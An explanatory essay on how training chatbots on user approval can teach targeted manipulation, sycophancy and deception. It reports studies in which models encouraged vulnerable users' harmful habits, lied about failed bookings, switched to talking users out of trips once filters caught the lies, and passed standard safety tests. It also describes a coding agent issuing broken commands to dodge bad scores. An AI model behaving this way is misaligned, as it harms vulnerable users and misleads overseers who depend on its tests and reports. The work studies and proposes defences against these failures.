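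We can't conclude much from the size of the protest either. By January 2026, only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Almost everyone else may have found something better, or they may have stopped using it because the company had changed the default model and most people use whatever an app opens with. The share was probably higher among paying subscribers, since the company had brought GPT-4o back at their request. People who had switched without regret had little reason to post about it, so the posts overrepresent those who felt the loss most.

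The company treated the protest as useful feedback anyway. OpenAI (2026) wrote that subscribers had told it they preferred GPT-4o's "conversational style and warmth", and that this feedback had directly shaped the personalities of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. The feedback reflected both considered approval and approval based on attachment, in unknown proportions, and it helped shape the models that everyone else then used.

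## What does a model learn when it is trained on user approval?

A model trained on approval learns to do more of whatever users approved of, which is often giving better answers. If some users approve of being misled, it can also learn to mislead those users while treating everyone else well. Experiments with simulated users have produced this behavior. Companies that trained models on real users' reactions have reported flattery and tricks to win approval, but not harm aimed at particular people.

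A small group of exploited users can decide which version of a chatbot gets more approval. Suppose a company tests each of two versions on 10,000 similar users. In both groups, 9,800 users approve 80% of the time. The other 200 approve 50% of the time if the chatbot is honest with them and 95% of the time if it exploits them.

| Users | Thumbs-up for the honest version | Thumbs-up for the exploiting version |
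|---|---|---|
| 9,800 others | 7,840 | 7,840 |
| 200 exploitable users | 100 | 190 |
| All 10,000 | 7,940 (79.4%) | 8,030 (80.3%) |

The exploiting version wins by 0.9 percentage points. A gap that small could be due to chance with 10,000 users on each side, but almost certainly not with a million, so a bigger test would only make the company more confident in the wrong answer.

The ratings don't reveal who the exploited users are, either. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a thumbs-up for the exploiting version came from one of them is

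(0.95 × 0.02) ÷ 0.803 = 2.4%

which is barely above the 2% for a user picked at random. Complaints are even less helpful. Only 10 of the 1,970 thumbs-down (0.5%) come from exploited users, so a company that reads its complaints first would find these users less often than if it read conversations at random.

The exploiting version could easily lose its lead. If it annoyed the other 9,800 users enough to lower their approval from 80% to 79%, it would lose 98 thumbs-up, more than the 90 it gained. A chatbot has to tell the 200 users apart from everyone else to reliably get more approval by exploiting them.

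### Training on simulated thumbs

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested whether training on approval teaches a model to do this. They call users gameable if a model can get positive feedback from them by harmful means. Their main experiments used Llama 3 8B, an openly available model from Meta. Meta had already trained it to be safe, and before the training on feedback it rarely did anything harmful in most of the four settings.

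| Setting | What the simulated user wants | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Help with a problem such as drinking, gambling or theft | Encourage the problem |
| Booking assistance | A flight, hotel, restaurant or event, but the booking software fails | Claim that the booking succeeded, or talk the user out of it |
| Action advice | Advice on doing something harmful for the first time, such as smoking | Leave out the risks |
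| Political questions | A view on a political issue | Agree with the user, however extreme the opinion |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote roughly 128,000 opening situations for these conversations, and Llama replied to a sample of them. Another copy of Llama then rated the replies from 1 to 10 from the user's point of view, except in action advice, where GPT-4o-mini rated them. The researchers treated the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down, and ignored the rest. KTO, a training method that learns from separate good and bad examples, made replies like those in the first group more likely and replies like those in the second less likely. The updated model then held new conversations, and the cycle repeated.

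When every user was gameable, the model began to behave harmfully within a few rounds of training. In one conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling habit asked about taking medication from work, selling it to buy lottery tickets and replacing it when she won. The model called her plan clever and told her how to hide it.

The researchers then mixed gameable users with others in therapy-style conversations. The background notes described gameable users as, for example, gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage their harmful habits while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

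A note that a user is gullible is an unusually strong hint, so the researchers also tried weaker ones. In one version, the notes differed only in the user's favourite colour, and the model learned to exploit the users who liked red. It learned this faster than with the notes about gullibility, perhaps because a safety-trained model is more careful with someone described as gullible. In another version, both kinds of user began with identical messages, so the model could distinguish them only by talking to them. After training, it behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and in 20% of conversations with the others, who would never have rewarded the harmful advice.

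These variations used equal numbers of gameable and other users, which makes guessing cheap. Suppose a harmful answer raises a gameable user's approval by 45 points, as in the example above, and lowers anyone else's by 60. It then pays off only if the chance that the user is gameable is above

60 ÷ (60 + 45) = 57%

If half the users are gameable, a weak hint is enough to reach that threshold, but if only 2% are, the hint has to be about 65 times as common among gameable users as among the rest. In real life, a user's favourite colour would never be that informative, but months of remembered conversations might be.

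### Why tests and filters missed it

Standard tests largely failed to detect the harm. Williams and colleagues tested for toxic language and for two kinds of sycophancy: changing an answer to a quiz question when the user suggests one, and praising a poem more when the user likes it. Models trained entirely on gameable users often scored about the same as before training, and the model trained with 2% gameable users was indistinguishable from the original. The tests included no users who resembled the gameable ones, so they didn't create the conditions in which the model behaved harmfully.

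Mixing standard safety data into the training barely reduced the harm in therapy talk, even when it made up as much as three quarters of the training data. But it improved the test scores, so a company relying on those tests could have wrongly concluded that it had fixed the problem.

Filtering the training data helped more. GPT-4o-mini removed conversations it classified as harmful before training. This often reduced harmful behaviour, but none of the four types of filter worked best in every setting. In the therapy and political-question settings, the filter caught most of the obviously harmful conversations, but the model still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that got through.

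In booking assistance, the filter stopped the model from falsely telling users that their bookings had succeeded. The model learned to talk users out of their plans instead, for example by asking whether they still wanted to visit New York in such weather. The user still has no ticket and doesn't know why, but a reviewer would find this tactic much harder to spot than a lie. The filter missed it even though the researchers' instructions explained that users could not see the error messages and that hiding them was deceptive.

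A reviewer who searched the model's written reasoning for signs of malice would rarely have found them either. When the researchers let a trained model reason in a private scratchpad before answering, it almost always justified its harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being. They caution that such reasoning may not reflect how a model arrives at its answer.

### Do the results depend on simulated users?

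No real person gave this feedback. The researchers instructed the simulated users to want what gameable users want, so their approval of harmful advice was an assumption of the experiment. Williams and colleagues also concede that some details are unrealistic. For instance, the booking software always failed, and simulated users who took the harmful step in the action-advice scenario enjoyed the result.

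They argue that a small minority of gameable users is enough, so the simulation doesn't have to be realistic for most people. That is a good answer to the worry that few people reward harmful advice, but not to the worry that those people may be hard to recognise. They also cite an experiment by Jiaxin Wen and co-authors (2024), in which training on human feedback led models to mislead paid evaluators about factual and coding questions. Those evaluators were real people, though the stakes were much lower.

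The results don't depend on one model. Google's Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters also learned harmful behaviour. The closest thing to a replication by another team is *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, in which Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) trained 11 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters in three of the four settings. Half of the users were gameable, and the researchers measured how much more harmfully each model treated them than the other users.

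Larger models were safer in therapy talk but more dangerous elsewhere. The rank correlation between model size and this gap in harm was −0.84 in therapy talk, +0.81 in action advice and +0.72 in political questions. To find out why, the researchers changed action advice step by step to resemble therapy talk. Telling the model that it was a therapist was enough to remove the link between size and harm. The results resembled those for therapy talk only when the researchers also stated the users' vulnerability explicitly and removed the differences in writing style. Larger models seem to respond better to an explicit warning that someone is vulnerable, but they are also better at noticing and exploiting messages that fish for validation.

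Safety training protected some models. Two models without it learned to exploit users in therapy conversations, while safety-trained models of the same size showed little or no such behaviour. But the models' initial behaviour didn't predict the outcome. Three Qwen models, with 4, 7 and 14 billion parameters, all started out treating the two kinds of user the same, yet the smallest became far more harmful than the other two. Most safety benchmarks didn't predict which models would become harmful either.

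Eshuijs and colleagues think their training method helped preserve the effects of safety training. The method compared five answers to the same message, so a harmful answer that the model almost never writes was unlikely to appear and earn a reward. Williams and colleagues picked the best 10 conversations out of 160, which gives a rare harmful answer more chances to appear. A company that collects thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from millions of conversations would probably encounter even rarer harmful answers.

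The replication also gives some reason for optimism, because exploitation was not the only way to win approval. In therapy conversations, the larger models earned high ratings from gameable users with much less harm, and asking the user questions tended to raise the rating. However, these models are small compared with today's leading chatbots, and their users were also simulated.

### How training turns a slight preference into a strong habit

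People don't have to like flattery much for training to produce a lot of it. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out the mathematics in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback). Suppose a user has made a mistake, and that before training a model sometimes agrees with it and sometimes corrects it. In the simplest case, a preference model gives every agreeing answer a score *d* points higher than every correction. If *β* is how hard training pushes towards high scores, then

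odds of agreeing after training = odds before × e^(*βd*)

A lead of half a point means people prefer the agreeing answer 62% of the time. If the model agrees with 20% of such mistakes before training, training with *β* = 2 raises that to 40%, and *β* = 4 raises it to 65%. If people slightly prefer corrections, *d* is negative and training makes the model more honest. If the model never agreed with the mistake before training, there is no agreement to amplify, which fits the finding that safety training can protect a model.

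Optimising for approval can make a model more honest on most questions but less honest on a large minority. The researchers took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's reply. For each question, they used publicly available preference models to score 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. The agreeing answers scored higher on average on roughly 30–40% of the questions. When the researchers then generated several answers and kept the highest-scoring one, sycophancy rose on those questions and fell on the others.

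Shapira and colleagues suspect that the bias is strongest when the person who asks the question also rates the answer, because someone who holds a false belief will tend to like answers that share it. They haven't tested this. If they are right, thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users are a riskier training signal than ratings from paid reviewers. Users also reveal a lot about themselves in conversation, which a model can use to tailor its answers, whereas it usually knows nothing about the reviewer who will rate it.

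One proposed remedy is to subtract points when an answer agrees with a false belief. This requires reliably detecting agreement and knowing that the belief is false. Developers can easily check the answer to a quiz question, but they can't look up whether a user's husband is plotting against her.

### What companies have seen with real users

In Meta's experiment with heart reactions, a chatbot trained on real users' approval became more cheerful but scored lower on helpfulness. The version trained most heavily on hearts received 28% more of them than the version trained without them, or about 1,280 per million prompts instead of 1,000. Han and colleagues found the largest gains in role-play, relationship support and companionship. The heavily trained version's helpfulness score fell by 16%. A version trained less heavily on hearts received 9.7% more of them, and its helpfulness score fell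 by 4%.

The chatbot also learned to say goodbye more often. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get a heart, because people often react at the end of a pleasant conversation. The share of replies containing the word rose from 0.7% to 2.8%, and in some conversations the chatbot said goodbye at every turn. Unlike the pressure companion apps put on people to stay, this is irritating rather than exploitative, but it shows that real users' approval can reward a superficial trick. The researchers compared averages, so we can't tell whether any of the 280 extra hearts came from people the replies had harmed.

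Approval is a better training signal when users can check what they are approving. Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in AI, trained a model on whether programmers accepted or rejected its suggestions. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Programmers can read and run the suggested code, so their approval taught the model to withhold suggestions that weren't useful.

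Even so, checking doesn't prevent every trick. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor also trains its coding agent, Composer, on users' responses. According to a summary on daily.dev, users complained less afterwards, but the model learned to issue broken commands to avoid a bad score and to put off edits by asking unnecessary questions.

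Feedback from a few users can also affect the answers a model gives everyone else. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) found that a small amount of malicious feedback was enough to spread false information through a model's answers.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o is the best-documented case of user approval misleading a company. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested alone, including better use of feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

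A small change in the weights given to reward signals can be enough to make a flattering answer outscore an honest one. Suppose the main signal scores the honest answer one point higher, while the thumbs signal scores the flattering answer two points higher. If the thumbs signal makes up 20% of the total, the honest answer scores 0.4 points higher overall. If it makes up 40%, the flattering answer scores 0.2 points higher.

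OpenAI's automated evaluations had generally looked good too, so the only warning came from the testers who thought the model felt off. The company had researchers studying related problems, but none of the tests it used to approve a release measured sycophancy. OpenAI later called its decision to side with the users in the A/B test over the testers "the wrong call".

Accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI says nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. The Decoder, summarising a New York Times investigation, reports that the team in charge of ChatGPT's tone had found the model too sycophantic. If that report is right, the company overruled a much more specific objection than it has acknowledged.

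The rollout finished on Friday, 25 April. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version. That version dated from March and had its own problems with sycophancy, according to The Decoder.

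This case doesn't prove that the thumbs data caused the problem. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and has not published a comparison of the update with and without the thumbs signal. The case also doesn't show that the model singled out vulnerable users. The flattery was so widespread that people who disliked it complained within days. A model that flattered only people who wanted it would have drawn fewer complaints and might have stayed in use much longer.

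OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a release, even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to expert testers and let some users try new models early. These changes address the mistake directly, because they allow OpenAI to put other evidence ahead of user approval.

Another promised change is less reassuring. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published days after the release, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and said the company would "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". That should help with flattery that people tire of, but not with someone like the woman in Singapore, who was satisfied for years. Feedback from people who have since learned the facts might work better, but a user can be satisfied for a long time without learning them.

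### Testing a preference model directly

Companies seldom train on raw thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings alone, so what their preference models reward matters too. Sharma and colleagues tested one such model at Anthropic. They had Claude Opus 4.5 write 3,600 conversations in which a chatbot might disempower the user, such as when the user asks it to confirm a dubious claim or make a personal decision. They kept the 360 that most often drew disempowering answers from a smaller model instructed to give them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote 32 answers to each, and Opus judged which were disempowering. For instance, when a user asked for a moral verdict, simply giving one counted as disempowering, but helping her think about her own values did not.

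The preference model then picked the highest-scoring answer from sets ranging from a single answer to all 32. The more answers it can choose from, the more clearly its choices show what it rewards. The researchers compared it with two artificial models, one that always chose a disempowering answer where it could and one that always avoided them. With the real preference model, the share of disempowering answers stayed close to where it had started, however many answers there were to choose from.

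This result is milder than the user ratings suggested, since conversations with disempowerment potential got an above-average share of thumbs-up. The most likely reason is that Anthropic had trained this preference model to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, not just answers that users like. The comparison was also fairer because the model compared answers to the same message, so differences in who chose to rate couldn't affect the result.

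The test may also have understated the effect. The researchers found that Opus sometimes judged nearly identical answers differently, and errors like these make a real change look smaller. If Opus got one answer in five wrong, a true rise from 50% to 60% would look like a rise from 50% to 56%. Opposite tendencies could also have cancelled out in the average, because the preference model sometimes favoured the disempowering answer and sometimes the better one. Preference models were similarly inconsistent on factual questions, rewarding agreement on some and correction on others.

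The invented conversations aren't typical of what people ask Claude, so the result doesn't show how often training goes wrong. It does suggest that a preference model trained with broader aims can remove much of the incentive to give disempowering answers. But a preference model that is neutral on average does little to reduce the disempowering answers a chatbot already gives.

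## Is a later or better informed verdict more reliable?

A later or better informed verdict is usually more reliable, if the facts reach the person and she believes them. In an experiment on shopping advice, people rated a misleading chatbot as highly as an honest one until they learned whether they had bought the right thing. But most of the mail-fraud victims who would have paid again without a warning still paid after several warnings, and most Claude users who had come to believe something false went on believing it.

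The obvious remedy for misleading approval is to get an informed verdict by asking people again once they know the facts or have lived with the results. Time alone doesn't make a verdict informed. The woman in Singapore had years to think about her friendship with "Elon Musk", but for most of that time she knew no more about who she was dealing with than at the start.

### What people would want if they knew more

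Some philosophers hold that what is good for a person depends on what she would want if she were better informed. In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt proposed a test he called cognitive psychotherapy. The person brings the relevant facts to mind repeatedly, vividly and at the right moments, and nobody uses prestige, rewards or loaded language to steer her. Brandt calls a desire rational if it would survive this process. Charlie would have stopped wanting to keep his savings in the fake trading app once he saw clearly where the money had gone. Brandt's conditions also rule out reflecting with the help of a chatbot that flatters the user.

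In *Moral Realism*, Peter Railton (1986) asks what a fully informed version of a person would want her actual self to want. His example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves a glass of milk. Lonnie doesn't realise he is dehydrated and that milk would upset his stomach further. If he knew, he would want someone in his position to drink clear fluids, so clear fluids are good for him even though he craves milk.

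Railton also explains why experience can help. If Lonnie happens to drink clear fluids and feels better, he will start to want them when he feels ill again, even if he never learns that he was dehydrated. He can learn this way because he feels the effect quickly. If milk soothed him for a year before it harmed him, he would learn to want milk.

On these views, a company should replace a user's first rating with her informed verdict rather than average the two, because she knows more when she gives the second. They also give a reason to respect considered approval, since the verdict of a user who knows the facts and still wants her chatbot is already informed.

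Nobody can give a person all the relevant facts, though, and vivid facts can put people off things that are good for them. A widower might enjoy his nightly conversations with a chatbot less after a long lecture on how language models predict words, but that wouldn't show that the conversations had been bad for him.

### Preferences that adapt to bad options

Informed preferences can still be a poor guide, because people adjust what they want to what they can get. Jon Elster (1983) analysed this in *Sour Grapes*, which takes its title from the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Elster distinguishes such adaptive preferences, which change without the person noticing, from a deliberate effort to be content with what one has. Telling the fox again that the grapes are out of reach wouldn't help, because he already knows that.

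In *Women and Human Development*, Martha Nussbaum (2000) describes women in a poor, dry part of Andhra Pradesh, India, who were severely malnourished and had no reliable clean water. Before a government programme reached them, they didn't consider themselves malnourished or their conditions unhealthy. Afterwards they protested and asked for clean water, electricity and a health visitor. Learning more changed their verdict, as Brandt and Railton would expect. But Nussbaum doesn't think their earlier contentment should have counted for much even if it had lasted. She would judge their situation by what they were able to do and be, including whether they could live in good health.

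This gives outsiders a lot of power, which Serene Khader (2011) tries to limit in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment*. She counts a preference as inappropriately adaptive if it is inconsistent with basic flourishing, formed under conditions that were bad for flourishing, and likely to change under better ones. A person may accept a bad bargain because she sees that the alternatives are worse, not because she thinks she deserves no better. Khader therefore wants outsiders to work out what is wrong together with the person affected, instead of assuming that the person's judgment is faulty.

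Someone who has nobody to confide in may decide that she prefers a chatbot to people anyway. She might still say so even if she knew everything about chatbots. On Khader's account, what she would prefer if she had good company matters more.

### What fraud victims did after a warning

Letters to suspected fraud victims offer a rough test of whether facts change people's minds. In Western Australia's Project Sunbird, police searched financial records for people sending money to five West African countries. The state's consumer agency then wrote to those who looked like victims, warning them that they might be being defrauded and encouraging them to stop paying.

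The Conversation reported on 1,969 first letters that the agency sent between March 2013 and July 2014. In the three months after the letter, about 66% of recipients sent no money and 14% sent less than in the three months before. Those who kept sending money got a second letter with more detail about the likely fraud. After that letter, 44% stopped and 33% sent less. Two recipients told the police that they had been on the verge of suicide before the letter came.

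Australia's national consumer regulator, the ACCC, tried the same approach in August 2014 and sent almost 1,500 letters in three months. About 60% of the recipients stopped sending money abroad for at least six weeks. The regulator warned that it was hard to draw firm conclusions so early and that some recipients might not be victims. Almost three quarters of those who contacted the regulator turned out to be victims, but its reported losses of $1.7 million, averaging $34,000 each, imply a group of only about 50 people.

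Neither project had a control group, so we don't know how many people would have stopped anyway. Some victims run out of money or work out the truth on their own. Someone who sent a relative money for a wedding has no reason to send more. Western Australia tracked payments only to the five countries, so it would have missed any that a fraudster redirected elsewhere.

The American trial of warnings by post did have a control group. In *Calling All Fraud Fighters!*, Langton, DeLiema and colleagues (2026) found that the full series of mailings reduced the share of people who sent money again by five percentage points (p = 0.029), though the counts fit a true reduction of anything from less than one point to almost ten. A conference abstract by DeLiema, Brannock and colleagues (2024), *A fraud awareness mail campaign significantly reduces rates of revictimization*, gave the relative reduction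 as 22.4%, but the counts in the full report give 18%.

In the American study, inspectors caught no new payment from 76.5% of the people who got the full series of warnings, compared with 71.4% of the people who got no warning. The first figure is higher than in either Australian project, and without the control group it would have made the warnings look very successful. If Australia was similar, most of the people who stopped after a letter would have stopped without one.

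The letters may well have worked better in Australia. American inspectors caught only some of the payments, so their figures overstate how many people in each group stopped paying. Many of the Americans had also been paying for years, and about three quarters of the addresses appeared in the fraudsters' old customer records. The American control group got something like a warning too, because the postal service returned their intercepted payments. But the Australian figures don't show how much of the 66% was due to the letter.

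The American trial isn't a perfect test of informed verdicts either, because people can get a letter without learning the facts. The researchers avoided the word "victim" because earlier work suggested that it threatens people's self-image and could make a warning backfire. Even so, many recipients may not have taken the letter in. In the full report, Langton and colleagues write that about 60% of the recipients who answered a survey remembered the letter, but a table in the same report shows that about 60% said they did not. The table is probably right, because the number of people who answered the follow-up questions roughly matches the number it lists as remembering the letter.

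About 85% of survey respondents wanted inspectors to alert them again if they replied to another scam. This is good evidence that many people welcome the facts, even embarrassing ones. But surveys came back from only a quarter of the addresses, and people who resented the letter had less reason to respond.

A change of mind after a warning tells us much more than a refusal to change. Suppose that half of a business's regular customers are victims and that a warning stops 18% of them, as in the American trial. Suppose it also frightens off 5% of the customers whom the business treats fairly. The chance that a customer who stops was a victim is then

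18 ÷ (18 + 5) = 78%

and the chance that a customer who carries on is a victim is

82 ÷ (82 + 95) = 46%

which is barely lower than the 50% we started with. A company that warned its users about a product's risks and found that most of them stayed would have learned very little about whether it was exploiting them.

Some victims trust a scheme enough to recruit for it. Consumer Protection WA's *Project Sunbird* describes a known victim who agreed in 2016 to stop collecting other people's money to "invest" in the fraud. If he had been asked whether he would recommend the scheme, as companies often ask customers about their products, he would have given the highest score. The agency says convincing victims often takes a long time. That makes sense if denial protects people from a loss they can't yet face, as it did for many victims of romance scams.

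### Claude users who regretted it and users who kept believing

Chatbot users' later verdicts seem to depend on the kind of harm they suffered. Sharma and colleagues looked for signs that Claude had actually distorted someone's actions or beliefs, and the cases of distorted actions ended very differently from the cases of distorted beliefs.

In one group of about 50 cases, users had sent partners, relatives or people they were dating messages that Claude had drafted or coached them on. Many regretted it at once, saying things like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". Some recipients had blocked the user or broken off contact.

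In another group of about 50, users had come to believe in conspiracies or other distorted stories, for example that a dead person was alive and stalking them. They also acted on these beliefs by confronting people, ending relationships and preparing public announcements, and some lost money or got into legal trouble. Most still believed the story and expressed no regret. This fits the thumbs ratings, which were above average for distorted beliefs and below average for distorted actions.

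Both groups had experienced consequences, but only the first had learned from them. A bad result corrects a belief only if the person who holds it would see the result as bad news. Someone who messages an ex-girlfriend gets an answer within hours, and the answer is hard to misread. But a man who thinks his colleagues are spying on him can treat a colleague's angry denial as more evidence of the plot.

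The method partly explains the contrast. The study's classifier used regret as one of the main signs of a distorted action, so we would expect these users to give poor ratings. Someone who sent Claude's message, got a friendly reply and was glad would not appear in the group. The study therefore doesn't show that people usually regret sending messages a chatbot wrote. The finding about beliefs is less circular, because a user can show that she has adopted a false belief without saying whether she is happy about it.

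Regret isn't always right either. Someone who breaks up with her boyfriend using a message Claude wrote may be miserable that evening and relieved a year later. Sharma and colleagues studied single conversations, so they could only record how people felt before the conversation ended.

Later verdicts can also be sound, as they were when Luettgau and colleagues asked people about GPT-4o's advice weeks after they received it. But nobody had an interest in hiding the results of that advice from them.

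### Training on hindsight

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) built the informed verdict into training in *RLHS*, which stands for reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation. A user who rates advice on the spot has to predict how it will turn out, and the chatbot that gave the advice has shaped her prediction. The chatbot can therefore earn a high rating by raising false hopes.

The researchers' main example is a shop. The chatbot sees a table with the prices and features of three products, and the customer, played by a language model, has to ask about the features. The customer might need a television with 8K resolution. After the conversation, the customer buys one of the products or leaves with nothing. In ordinary training, the customer then chooses the better of two such conversations. With hindsight simulation, a language model first works out what happens next, for example that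 the television arrives and isn't 8K, and the customer chooses after learning this. The developers then train the chatbot on these choices as usual.

To check whether approval matched the actual outcome, the researchers scored each purchase separately. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product without the required feature scored −1. For a suitable product, the score was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, so someone who paid $1,500 when the cheapest suitable television was $1,000 scored 0.67.

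Training on immediate approval taught the chatbot to lie. In one example, it claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did. One model, Llama-2-7B, ended up with an average rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while its customers' average benefit was −0.71, worse than if they had bought nothing. When the researchers trained the same model with hindsight, its average rating was 0.41 and the average benefit was 0.18.

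They then tested two versions of another model on 200 real people, who tried to buy a product with a particular feature. Participants rated the chatbot after deciding whether to buy, and again after buyers had learned whether the product was suitable. Buyers could then return it.

| What the researchers measured | Chatbot trained on immediate approval | Chatbot trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
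| Rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Actual benefit (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret, measured by returns | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings did not distinguish between the two chatbots, but the second ratings clearly favoured the honest one. This is the strongest evidence that an informed verdict can expose a system that users had approved of.

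The first ratings were sometimes informative. For the chatbot trained with hindsight, people who benefited more also gave higher ratings straight away, but Liang and colleagues found no significant link for the other chatbot. How much a company can learn from a rating therefore depends on how honest the chatbot is. A company might find that its ratings track real benefit, start training on them, and so destroy that link.

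The simulated outcomes don't have to be very accurate. When a much smaller model simulated them, the average benefit fell only from 0.18 to 0.12. The simulation works because it doesn't depend on what the chatbot told the customer, so the chatbot gains nothing by raising false hopes.

### When the deception outlasts the delay

Hindsight can only correct a deception that comes to light before the user gives her verdict. Liang and colleagues prove that feedback approaches an ideal verdict as the delay grows, but their guarantee requires a long enough delay. Suppose that each step of waiting multiplies the importance of an outcome by *γ*, a number slightly below 1, and that the user gives her verdict after *N* steps. The largest possible error is then proportional to

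*γ*^(*N* + 1)

which is also the share of the total weight that falls on outcomes after the verdict. If an outcome counts 3% less for each month it is delayed, *γ* is 0.97. A verdict after three months leaves out 89% of the weight, a verdict after a year leaves out 67%, and one after four years still leaves out 22%. If all the harm comes late, the early verdict can be entirely wrong.

Fraudsters already take advantage of this by paying out at first, as the fake trading platforms and MMM did. An investor who had received real money would have seemed well informed.

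Training on delayed feedback could even favour deceptions that last longer. Suppose users discover one of a chatbot's deceptions within a week and another only after two years. Feedback collected after a month would penalise the first and reward the second. Liang and colleagues didn't test this, but Williams and colleagues saw something similar. When they filtered out lies about failed bookings, the model learned to talk users out of their trips instead.

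A longer delay doesn't help if the user never sees the real outcome. If Charlie had waited another year, the screen would have shown him a larger profit. In the shopping study, the buyers learned the truth from the researchers, not from living with a television. This worked because the researchers had a table of the right answers, and the buyers only had to decide how much those answers mattered to them. That division of labour is sensible because an outsider can check a television's resolution but can't know how much a buyer cares about it.

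Nobody has such a table for friendship. A company could show a user what a year of nightly conversations would do to her only if it already knew the effects. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that more complicated situations, with effects that unfold over many stages, will need simulations that adapt to the person and the context.

### Reliance that a person would endorse on reflection

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's description of how it wants Claude to behave, uses a similar idea when it describes acceptable forms of reliance as "those that a person would endorse on reflection". For example, a user who asks for a piece of code may not want to learn how to write it. The case is different if she has said that she wants to improve her skills, or if Claude can reasonably infer that depending on it is not in her interest. If a user relies on Claude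 for emotional support, Claude can give that support while showing that it cares about the user having other people to turn to.

The standard depends on what the user would approve of, so a thumbs-up now can't settle whether it has been met. Like Railton's account, it relies on a judgment she may never make, and Claude has to guess that judgment, often from a single conversation.

The sentence also leaves open what the person knows while she reflects. Charlie could have reflected for a week on his S$80,000 profit and endorsed every payment. If reflection means thinking it over while knowing the facts, the standard gives the right answer in his case. The same is true for the Claude users who believed in conspiracies. Their present endorsement is worth little, but they would probably judge their reliance on Claude differently if they knew it had agreed with whatever they proposed.

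Attachment is harder to handle. Vera, the romance-scam victim who bought her scammer a webcam, had thought about the relationship a lot and gave several reasons for continuing it, including that she would be alone without him. More reflection might have given her more reasons to continue. We can say that she would not endorse the relationship only if we imagine her without the attachment, and it's not obvious that this imagined person's verdict should count as hers.

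Adaptive preferences, which people form to fit the options they have, are an even harder case. Sharma and colleagues describe some of the most dependent Claude users asking it whether to shower or eat first, and some dismissing therapy because it had not helped them in years. In about a quarter of the conversations with moderate or severe reliance, the user's other sources of support had collapsed. Such a person might understand exactly what Claude is and still endorse relying on it because she has nothing better. She could be right, and taking Claude away might leave her worse off.

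Besides the user's endorsement, Askell and colleagues consider whether reliance is in her "genuine interest", and they tell Claude to draw on what people have long understood about being good for one another. Flattery, manipulation, encouraging isolation, moralising and paternalism all count against a relationship. This brings the standard closer to Nussbaum's, since some things count as bad for a person even if she approves of them. It covers more of the hard cases but leaves more to Claude's judgment and less to the user's.

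No published evidence shows how well Claude applies the standard. Anthropic published this version in January 2026, and the main sample in Sharma and colleagues' study dates from the month before, so it can't be used to test how Claude applies it. The advice on emotional support does at least suit the user who has nobody else. Claude can keep helping her while encouraging her to find other company, and if she finds it, her verdict on Claude will no longer depend on having nobody else.

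## How could oversight detect exploitation that users approve of?

Oversight is most likely to detect exploitation that users approve of if it combines several kinds of evidence that don't depend on users' opinions of the system. Banks already do this for customers who trust a fraudster, by looking for unusual payments, holding them and asking questions. AI companies could look for similar signs in conversations, in users' lives and in tests with simulated users. But if exploited users are a small minority, most alarms from any single detector will be false.

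### How banks catch romance fraud

Britain's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), reviewed 60 confirmed romance frauds at six banks and payment firms. The FCA's *Combating romance fraud* (2025) reports losses of £100 to £428,249 per case.

A bank can see a romance fraud victim's payments, though not the courtship. One customer tried to make five payments to the same new payee in one day. None was large, but the bank's software held the last two for staff to review, which prevented further losses. Other useful signs were a customer's first cryptocurrency payment, a payee with a history of fraud concerns, and loan money that went straight out again through a money transfer service. In a quarter of the cases, victims had raised money by borrowing or by selling what they owned.

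Holding a payment gives staff time to talk to the customer. One employee shared case studies of romance scams, and by the time they rang back, the customer had become suspicious too. Others helped customers search for the fraudster's photographs online. One firm called a victim 11 times in six weeks. Another firm relied heavily on standard chat scripts, and nearly all of its cases in the review went badly.

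In 42% of the cases, victims gave the bank misleading explanations, often under the fraudster's influence. Some said they had met the fraudster in person, and one supplied fabricated documents. The other 58% were not necessarily truthful, since the bank may never have questioned them. Honest answers didn't always stop the payment. One customer told staff that they wanted to send cryptocurrency to Iraq because a "partner" in the military could accept nothing else. Staff saw screenshots of the conversations but approved the payment, and they missed the fraud in four separate interventions.

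The banks also missed patterns that seem obvious in hindsight. One victim made 403 payments in a year and lost more than £72,000. The payments averaged only about £180, so a rule that checks payments one at a time could easily pass them all. Another firm missed six overseas payments totalling over £131,000 from a customer who had never made similar payments.

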